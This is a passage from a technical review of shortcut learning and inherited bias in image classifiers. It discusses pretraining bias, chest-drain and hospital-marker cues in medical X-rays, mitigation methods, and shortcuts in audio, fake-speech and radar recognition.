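Finally, the team looked for cues that networks had learned from ImageNet. A yellow circle makes ImageNet networks more likely to predict "tennis ball", and a pattern of crossed wires makes "chain-link fence" more likely. The team drew these patterns on test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that include neither tennis balls nor fences. The predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted strongly towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, while those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. Pretraining clearly caused the sensitivity, but it is less certain that the tennis ball images did, because a network pretrained on ImageNet without them might also respond to yellow circles.

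| Cue | Target images | Fixed features | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias remains | Weaker bias remains |
| Yellow square | Squares at random | Bias partly remains | Bias removed |
| People beside dogs | No people | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Gender as a sign of age | Only women | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Gender as a sign of age | Half women, half men | Bias remains | Bias remains |
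| Circle or wire pattern | Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Bias remains | Bias remains |

A balanced target set thus removed the bias in only one case, the artificial square with full fine-tuning.

Pretraining can also pass on a preference for certain positions in the image. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet depended slightly less on position after fine-tuning than those trained from scratch. Some position bias from ImageNet still carried over to the fine-tuned models.

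### Overwriting a bias with target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to recognise gender in CelebA, which gave it strong gender features. For comparison, they pretrained others to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network wrongly classifies as having it.

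The network with gender features was more biased than every comparison network for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for seven other attributes. The bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data or harder to learn than gender. More target images reduced it, and the networks became about equally biased after roughly 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

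Wang and Russakovsky then varied the target data. In their test set, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The team fine-tuned a network with standard pretraining on images with the same share, the natural choice, and on images with higher shares. They raised the share either by replacing some images with new ones or by reweighting the existing images. The table shows the results on the unchanged test set. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

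| Women among people with eye bags in the target data | AUROC, new images | Gap, new images | AUROC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Using new images to go from 20% to 30% reduced the gap by about two fifths, with almost no loss in AUROC. At 40%, the gap nearly disappeared, but AUROC fell by 0.03. Reweighting was less effective, probably because it repeats the same few counterexamples.

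The approach also worked when the source dataset lacked certain kinds of object. The team fine-tuned networks on 128 images to recognise household objects from many countries. When 10% of these images came from the geographically diverse Dollar Street collection, the top five predictions of a network pretrained on ImageNet included the right object 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on a more diverse dataset. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20% increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. Both initial scores were very low, so the experiment is better evidence about training with scarce data than about finished models.

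### How far the two studies conflict

Both studies find that biases can survive full fine-tuning and that better target data can remove them, but they differ on how reliably the data do so. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. That fits the yellow-square result, where balanced data removed the bias only when no layers were frozen. It does not explain the CelebA result, where a gender bias survived full fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women.

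Several other differences could explain it. In Salman and colleagues' experiment, the source and target tasks were the same, so the network had already learned to use gender as a sign of age, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender but not to connect it with eye bags or earrings. Salman and colleagues also made only about 200 updates to the weights when fine-tuning on CelebA, using fixed settings, while Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate. ResNet-18 may also be unusually prone to keeping a bias. When Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures, all of them were less affected by the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

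The two studies also set different standards, so a small inherited bias could count as a failure in the first and a success in the second. Salman and colleagues looked for any remaining difference between networks from biased and unbiased sources. Wang and Russakovsky looked for a model with little bias and good accuracy, and were willing to overcorrect the target data to get it.

A later study of CLIP models seems to support Wang and Russakovsky, but it tested too few models to be strong evidence. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP models of similar accuracy to the same language model and trained only the connection. None of their 28 comparisons showed a statistically significant correlation between social bias before and after this training. The features that reached the language model also became more alike, with their average similarity rising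 from 0.940 to 0.994. Ramos and colleagues conclude that bias from pretraining is largely irrelevant in this setting. With only ten models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest they found was 0.61, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Very small target sets can work well if the developer controls which cue predicts the label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took portraits of women from CelebA and made a copy of each with the hair changed from blond to another colour or the reverse. Because the two versions differed in little else, only hair colour predicted the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, even though the small set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy.

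Salman and colleagues had also fine-tuned on women only, but their networks kept the gender bias. The linear model suggests that when a target set contains no men, the network's treatment of men depends largely on its pretraining, which would explain why the results differ. Salman and colleagues had deliberately linked gender with age in their source data, whereas CLIP had probably not learned an equally strong link between gender and hair colour. A developer who uses a small target set should therefore test the finished model on the groups and objects missing from that set.

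## Why the defences weaken on medical images

A cow usually fills much of a photograph. On a chest X-ray, the sign of a disease may be a faint line, much harder to detect than a treatment tube, a marker in the corner or the noise of one hospital's scanner. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the shortcut cue is often more available than the intended feature. Medical datasets also tend to come from only a few hospitals, and many image changes that don't affect the label of a cow photograph can change a diagnosis.

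### Markers and scanner traces

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier, which could identify a hospital system by a metal token. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

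A convolutional network trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One possible clue is the token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the left or right side of the body, which a convolutional filter can detect in any corner.

Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. The team divided the network's last feature map into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. This may overstate how widely the traces are spread, because each region in such a deep network can draw on much of the image. Compton and colleagues succeeded with a patch of only 8 × 8 pixels, which is better evidence that scanners and image processing leave traces throughout an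 image.

Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the cue either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognising the machine would help a model predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand.

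### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In the data from Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images, or both. The table shows the networks' AUROC on new patients.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
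| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but within either system it was no better than a network trained there alone. Most of the apparent gain came from telling the two systems apart, as in the earlier calculation with two hospitals. Ranking patients only by hospital system, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

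The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore mainly shows how inflated the first figure was. Combining the sources may even have helped in Indiana, since both networks trained on a single source scored lower there. However, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

To isolate the effect of the difference in disease rates, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each source varied.

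| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital system predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the ordinary test. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a cue, because the sets had the same size and overall disease rate. Performance on the Indiana images seemed to fall as the hospital became more predictive, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it is less certain how much the shortcut hurt there.

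Some of the original difference in disease rates came from the labels. Mount Sinai's labelling program counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A model can therefore learn a hospital's way of writing reports as if it were part of the disease.

### COVID-19 and the limits of testing elsewhere

Early in the pandemic, researchers often took COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and images of other patients from another. Müller and Berens (2026) report in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that in one widely used dataset, nearly all the positive cases came from a single source and the negative ones from other hospitals and periods. A model could therefore get almost every diagnosis right by recognising the source. Collecting more images this way would have added hardly any counterexamples.

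In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) traced the predictions of systems trained on such data back to features of the image. The systems relied on side markers, annotations and patterns at the image border instead of signs of disease. They looked accurate but failed on images from new hospitals.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a model can do well at a new hospital without using signs of disease, since a shortcut may work there too. For example, if doctors everywhere take portable X-rays of their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable X-rays can pass a test in any hospital.

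Selecting images carefully can help more than collecting more of them. Müller and Berens cite the COVID-19 study as evidence that excluding shortcut cues can improve performance on outside data, even if the dataset becomes smaller. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with networks that were each designed to detect one kind of cue. In COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis. Neither predicted it in three datasets curated by medical professionals, although these could still contain untested cues.

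### Chest drains

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Hospitals everywhere treat it with a drain, which a model can use as a cue for the condition.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tested a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, and then recorded which test images showed one. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without them.

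About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. A diagnostic model needs to find the untreated cases, because they can be fatal. When the model predicted pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for images with drains and 60% of the time for those without.

A specialist had to spend time finding this shortcut, but a simple program could have hinted at it. The team grouped the pneumothorax images by similarity in the network's features and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same method did not separate the important subgroups in a dataset of bone X-rays.

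Drains can also make a model look biased against one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the AUROC for pneumothorax differed significantly between men and women on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The difference was no longer significant when both sexes had the same share of drains in the test set. The drains apparently explain much of the original difference, though some may remain.

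### Augmentations that change the diagnosis

None of the usual augmentations removes a drain from an X-ray, and several can make the label false. A horizontal flip moves the heart to the right side of the chest, which is a rare medical condition. Changing the colours may help make a model less sensitive to how a laboratory stains its tissue slides, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but unusually dark cell nuclei can also be a sign of cancer. Most of the medical models tested by Burgert and colleagues depended on colour, and an augmentation program cannot separate the useful colour information from the rest.

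Random cropping is risky when the lesion is small. The standard random crop keeps 54% of the image area on average, so if a tiny lesion is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, the crop will miss it about 46% of the time. The network then trains on an image that looks healthy but is labelled as diseased. If a long drain is still visible in the crop, cropping may strengthen the shortcut.

*SULBA* (Abe and Nyathi, 2026) compared common augmentations on 27 medical datasets. On 2D images, horizontal flips lowered the average classification score, as did MixUp when applied to every image. Random rotation improved a ResNet-18 by 0.56%, but the uncertainty was ±0.91 points. Flipping was most harmful on OrganMNIST, a set of 3D scans, probably because it has separate classes for left and right organs.

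The paper's own method shifts the image in one direction and wraps the pixels that pass the edge around to the opposite side. It had the best average result, with a gain of 1.27% for ResNet-18 on 2D images. Because the method keeps every pixel, it cannot crop out a lesion, but it can split a chest between opposite sides of the image. It also leaves in the markers and drains that a model can use as shortcuts.

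A more targeted augmentation adds a disease to a real X-ray. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an image generator controlled by short text descriptions. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases the team kept for its experiments, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of images.

The team first tested four existing models on the edited images. All four became more likely to predict diseases the team had not added. For Ark+, a model trained on many chest X-ray datasets, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles. Part of this rise may be correct, because the generator often also enlarged the heart.

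The researchers then trained a network on both real and edited images. AUROC improved by 3% to 19% on two datasets, but one had been used to train the image generator and the other had supplied the real training images. On outside data, AUROC improved by 1% to 11% for five of six diseases. The edits weakened one shortcut, but because each edit added only one disease, the network learned a slight shortcut in the opposite direction, underestimating the other diseases when one was present.

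### Features learned from photographs

Most medical networks start from ImageNet weights, although X-rays have little in common with photographs of dogs and cars. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Zhang and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining barely improved accuracy on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and that much smaller networks trained from scratch did about as well. Pretraining sped up learning, but part of the speedup came from the scale of the weights rather than from useful features.

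Networks designed for ImageNet also tend to take small images. Zech and colleagues, who reduced their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, warn that this can remove signs of disease and make a model depend more on other cues. Reducing an X-ray from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 shrinks a four-pixel line to less than half a pixel, but a drain or a metal token is more likely to remain visible.

The choice of pretraining data can affect how much a network relies on shortcuts even when it does not affect accuracy. In *Source Matters* (2024), Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues took networks pretrained on either ImageNet or RadImageNet, a large collection of medical scans, and adapted them to chest X-rays and CT scans that contained artificial or natural shortcut cues. The networks performed similarly on ordinary tests, but those pretrained on ImageNet were much more likely to rely on the cues. A developer who ran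 only ordinary tests would therefore have no reason to prefer RadImageNet.

However, medical pretraining does not remove the drain shortcut. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large pretrained models, six of them medical. They froze each model's features and trained a new last layer to detect pneumothorax. The medical models had AUROCs between 0.877 and 0.964, and the two general models had 0.870 and 0.871.

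The team then looked only at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. The table shows each model's sensitivity, the share of these cases it found.

| Model | Pretraining | Drain, frozen features | No drain, frozen features | No drain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | Medical | 0.939 | 0.483 | 0.586 |
| BiomedCLIP | Medical | 0.837 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| CheXagent | Medical | 0.933 | 0.520 | 0.448 |
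| MedImageInsight | Medical | 0.967 | 0.500 | 0.720 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical | 0.956 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| RAD-DINO | Medical | 0.935 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| DINOv2 | General | 0.838 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| SigLIP2 | General | 0.867 | 0.440 | 0.379 |

Most of the medical models found more cases than the general ones when the image showed a drain, but they had no clear advantage when it didn't. Some of the benefit of medical pretraining may therefore come from recognising drains better. The figures for images without drains are imprecise because they come from only 138 patients, divided among five test rounds.

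The pneumothoraces with drains were probably no easier to see than those without. In a second task, the models had to outline the pneumothorax, and they did poorly whether or not there was a drain. The best model after fine-tuning, which the team had trained from scratch, scored 0.308 without drains and 0.248 with them, where 1 is a perfect outline. A drain can indicate that a patient has a pneumothorax, but it gives little help with tracing its edge.

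Fine-tuning the whole network helped MedImageInsight and Ark+ significantly, but not the other six models. This fits the earlier finding that a bias can survive fine-tuning. Here the models also kept learning the shortcut from the target data, in which about 74% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% of the others.

### A smaller gap in MedCLIP

A more recent result looks better at first. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a CLIP-type model pretrained on medical images and text. They froze its ResNet-50 and trained 17 simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images, each using features from a different depth. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a gap of 0.028, compared with 0.17 in the DenseNet-121 tested by Oakden-Rayner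 and colleagues.

This does not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. If the AUROC is calculated separately for patients with and without drains, a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap, because the images within each group don't differ in whether they contain a drain. The shortcut would show up in comparisons between the groups, such as an untreated pneumothorax against a healthy lung with a drain. A gap can also arise without a shortcut if the pneumothoraces in one group are harder to see.

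The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains in the images with pneumothorax, but a network labelled them in the rest. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. But according to the labels, 46% of the test patients without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 11% in the data used by Li and colleagues. The two sets of patients differ, but a gap this large could also reflect labelling errors.

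The probes also revealed poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of disease, about 70% have the disease. MedCLIP's last probe was overconfident for patients with and without drains, although slightly less so for those with drains. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients.

Pedersen and colleagues also measured how far the predictions moved from 0.5 at each depth. For pneumothorax, the predictions stayed close to 0.5 until the thirteenth of 16 blocks of layers and then moved away, most for patients with the disease. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, networks picked up local marks in late layers and noise across the whole image in early ones. The late change is therefore consistent with a drain shortcut, but it is weak evidence for one because the signs of pneumothorax are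 also local and might appear at the same depth.

### Separating the disease from the cue

When the four defences are not enough, developers can use the cue labels directly. Müller and Berens compared several ways to do this. In one task, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, with the patient's sex as the shortcut cue. The team selected training images so that disease and sex matched in 95% of them. In another, the network had to find small deposits called drusen in retinal scans, with a faint artificial filter as the cue.

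The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which showed the network the rare combinations more often. The others were meant to separate, or disentangle, the features of the disease from those of the cue. The network reduced each image to four numbers and used two to predict the disease and two to predict the cue. An additional penalty discouraged any statistical link between the two pairs.

Distance correlation is one such penalty. For every two images in a batch, the program calculates the distance between their disease numbers and the distance between their cue numbers. The penalty is high if images that differ greatly in one set of numbers also tend to differ greatly in the other. A second version trains another network to estimate how much information the two sets of numbers share. A third, adversarial training, adjusts a single set of features until a classifier can no longer predict the cue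 from them.

The table shows AUROC when the link between disease and cue was reversed in the test data. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could recognise the patient's sex from the disease numbers; chance is 50%.

| Method | Lung fluid, reversed cue | Drusen, reversed cue | Sex recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
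| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Shared information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |

Rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of the improvement on the X-rays. Adding distance correlation gained another 0.01, which is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Combining the two methods had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans and removed more information about sex from the disease features.

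Distance correlation did little on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because the penalty conflicted with the training data. If disease and sex match in 95% of the images, even perfect features for the two are strongly linked, so the penalty discourages them. Rebalancing removes that conflict. The penalty based on shared information did not need rebalancing, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

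These methods need a cue label for every training image, and the experiments included only one known cue. Müller and Berens note that a model may switch to another shortcut once the first is suppressed, as in the experiments with several cues described earlier. The methods also helped less when the cue was less strongly linked to the disease.

### Calibrating to a common disease rate

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) describes a newer method that corrects the network's output without changing the network. The method is based on the observation that ordinary training teaches a model the disease rate in each group. Suppose 75% of the training patients with drains have a pneumothorax, but only 25% of those without drains do. If the lungs in an image give no useful information, a well-calibrated model will predict 75% for a patient with a drain and 25%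 for one without.

The correction replaces each group's disease rate with a common one. It is easiest to write in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (common odds / group odds)

With a shared disease rate of 50%, the shared odds are 1. The group odds are 3 for patients with drains and 1/3 for those without. If the model predicts 60% for a patient with a drain, the odds are 1.5. Dividing by 3 gives 0.5, or a probability of 33%. If it predicts 40% for a patient without a drain, the odds are 0.67, and dividing by 1/3 gives 2, or 67%. The second patient now ranks above the first because the rest of the image contained more evidence of disease.

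A model's raw predictions may not be well calibrated to begin with, so Kina and Petersen fit the correction to data:

1. They train the model in the ordinary way.
2. They divide the validation images into those with drains and those without.
3. Within each group, they weight the images so that diseased and healthy patients count equally.
4. For each group, they fit a curve that converts the model's score into a probability.
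5. For a new patient, they check for a drain and apply the curve for that group.

The correction was tested on CheXpert with two comparisons. In the aligned comparison, patients with pneumothorax had chest drains and the others did not, so using drains as a shortcut gave the right answer. In the misaligned comparison, only the patients without pneumothorax had drains, so the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The table shows AUROC before and after the correction.

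| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.226 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet ranked a healthy patient with a drain above an untreated patient with pneumothorax in about 77% of the misaligned pairs. The correction raised the misaligned AUROC to 0.73. The aligned AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, as we would expect when a model can no longer rely on the drain, although the paper describes both figures as rising. For the two frozen models, the misaligned result was higher than the aligned one after the correction, so the method may have overcorrected.

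Kina and Petersen combined the two AUROCs into a score that is high only if both are. For the DenseNet, the correction raised this score from 0.37 to 0.73, while retraining the last layer on balanced data gave 0.56. They also tested a training penalty that brings the model's average scores for patients with and without drains closer together, applied separately to diseased and healthy patients. With MedImageInsight, this penalty worked slightly better than the correction made after training (0.83 against about 0.80).

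The test set had only 100 images, spread evenly over the four combinations of drain and disease. Each AUROC was therefore computed from about 25 diseased and 25 healthy patients, so it could easily be off by 0.1. The drain labels for CheXpert came mostly from a classifier, though the team kept only its most confident predictions.

More fundamentally, the method does not normally change the order of patients within a group, because calibration curves of this kind normally rise steadily. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the correction can change the predicted probabilities, and therefore how many patients the model flags, but it cannot help the model distinguish patients with a collapsed lung from those without one.

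## Satellite, radar, microscope and sound images

Image models can also classify data from satellites, radars, microscopes and microphones. Developers usually start with the architectures, augmentations and pretrained weights that work for photographs. These rest on assumptions about photographs that often don't hold for other images.

### Which assumptions fail

Convolution suits images in which a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears and nearby pixels are related. Standard augmentation is suitable when mirroring an image or shifting its colours leaves the label correct. Pretraining on photographs produces filters for red, green and blue channels, which suit new images only if their channels are similar.

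The table shows how well these assumptions hold for four kinds of image. A radar image records the strength of reflected radio waves. A fluorescence microscope records light from several dyes, each marking a different part of the cell. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

| Assumption | Satellite | Radar | Fluorescence microscope | Spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
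| Position doesn't matter | Holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Fails for frequency |
| Nearby pixels belong together | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Partly fails, as one sound can span distant frequencies |
| Flips keep the label | Holds, as for rotations | Uncertain, as a flip can move the radar shadow to the wrong side | Holds, as for rotations | Usually fails |
| Colour shifts keep the label | Partly, as colour can identify vegetation | No colour | Partly, as brightness can show a treatment's effect | No natural colour |
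| Colour filters suit the input | Only for visible light | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

### Why a spectrogram is not a photograph

To make a spectrogram, a program cuts a recording into short overlapping slices and calculates the strength of each frequency in each slice. Every slice becomes one column of the picture. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* that a shift along the time axis does not change the nature of a sound, but a large shift along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound.

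Suppose each row of a spectrogram covers 50 Hz. A 200 Hz note with overtones at 400 and 600 Hz appears in rows 4, 8 and 12. Moving this pattern up two rows gives 300, 500 and 700 Hz. But the same kind of note at 300 Hz would have overtones at 600 and 900 Hz, so the shifted pattern is not a higher version of the original note.

A logarithmic frequency axis solves part of this problem, because equal distances on it represent equal ratios. With 12 rows per octave, moving the note up seven rows multiplies each frequency by about 1.5, which gives 300, 600 and 900 Hz. *Invariances and Data Augmentation for Supervised Music Transcription* (2017) uses this property so that one filter can recognise a major chord at any pitch. Sharing filters across a logarithmic axis improved note classification more than sharing them across a linear one. Full translation invariance would still be wrong for a network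 that has to name the note, because moving the pattern along the axis changes the pitch.

Other defaults designed for photographs also cause problems with spectrograms. Enlarging part of a spectrogram changes the sound's duration and frequency range. Colours depend on the plotting software, and McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical reason to use them as input. If different programs drew the spectrograms of different classes, a model could use the colour scheme as a shortcut.

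Several architectures treat time and frequency differently. *Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019) describes networks that treat each frequency as a separate channel, so their filters move only along the time axis. *Hybrid Spectrogram and Waveform Source Separation* (2021) keeps convolution along the frequency axis but adds a code that identifies the frequency.

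Nam (2025), in *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection*, instead mixes the outputs of several filters in proportions that vary with frequency:

y(t, f) = Σ π_i(f) · y_i(t, f)

Here y_i is the output of filter i at time t and frequency f, and π_i(f) is the filter's weight at that frequency, which the network calculates from the recording. On DESED, a dataset of household sounds, the improvement over ordinary convolution was 7.56%, or 10.98% with the best variant. These gains are good evidence that ordinary convolution suits sound imperfectly, but they come from a standard accuracy test and do not show that the network relies less on shortcuts.

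### Silence in fake-speech detection

ASVspoof 2019 is a widely used dataset for training and testing detectors of synthetic speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that its genuine recordings tend to have much longer silences at the beginning and end than the synthetic ones. Speech generators usually produce little silence there, partly because developers trim it from the training data.

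The team trained a small network using only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misclassifies equal shares of genuine and fake recordings.

Three larger networks had error rates of 5.9% to 8.3% on whole recordings. When the team trimmed the silence, the rates rose to between 26% and 27%. Random cropping to 2.4-second excerpts, which makes the length of the silence harder to use, gave error rates of 19% to 25%.

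The excerpts contained enough information to detect fakes from familiar generators. On the development set, which used the same six generators as the training set, the networks' error rates on excerpts were only 0.6% to 4.5%. The final test used 13 generators, most of them new. What the networks had learned from the speech was much less useful for detecting fakes from the new generators, but the silence cue still worked because many of these generators also left out the silence. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore do well on fakes from new generators if they contain the same cue as the training fakes.

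Pretraining on speech does not remove this shortcut. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) froze WavLM, a model pretrained on 960 hours of speech, and trained small classifiers on the features from each of its 12 layers. When the classifiers were trained on recordings that included silence, trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

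They also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The table shows equal error rates for the fourth layer.

| Training recordings | ASVspoof, with silence | ASVspoof, trimmed | In-the-Wild, with silence | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With silence | 1.48% | 7.75% | 18.26% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

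Trimming silence made the classifier score worse on ASVspoof but slightly better on In-the-Wild, where silence is no longer a useful cue. Genuine ASVspoof recordings began with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence and fake ones with 0.05 seconds, while the In-the-Wild medians were zero for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for fake ones. The improvement from 18.26% to 15.08% is within the uncertainty due to the choice of speakers, but trimming both training and test recordings gave a statistically significant improvement in 11 of 24 settings.

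Trimming silence can also remove useful evidence. Silence in a real recording contains faint background noise, which a generator may not reproduce well. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that detectors could still recognise some fakes from the silence alone, and that both its duration and its content helped. The background noise may be an intended feature, even though the length of the silence is a shortcut cue.

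### The ground around a radar target

MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been the main test of radar recognition for more than 25 years. Modern networks reach about 99% accuracy on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of this accuracy depends on the vehicles. (SAR stands for synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes received from different positions into one image.)

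Shaya took a ConvNeXt pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it on radar images with the central 96 × 96 of 128 × 128 pixels blanked out, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle in 73.3% of images, compared with 10% by chance. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes such results partly to correlated backgrounds in MSTAR, which also keep the ordinary test from revealing the problem.

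ATRNet-STAR is a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya repeated the test on it, first with the same scenes in training and testing, then with new scenes in testing. The table shows accuracy for networks trained and tested on whole images, on the background alone, or on a square around the vehicle.

| Dataset | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
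|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Collecting images in several scenes did not remove the shortcut, because the background still predicted the vehicle within those scenes. In new scenes the background was misleading, and removing it raised accuracy by eight points.

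Most of the drop remained, however. The vehicle-only network was 94.7% accurate on held-out images from its training scenes but 30.8% accurate in new ones. The background may still have caused some of the remaining drop. The vehicle-only square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 × 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of the square was usually ground.

Shaya also tested whether more varied viewing angles help when the number of images stays the same. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, taken at one, two or three angles, and tested at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. More variety did not help on average, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test angle.

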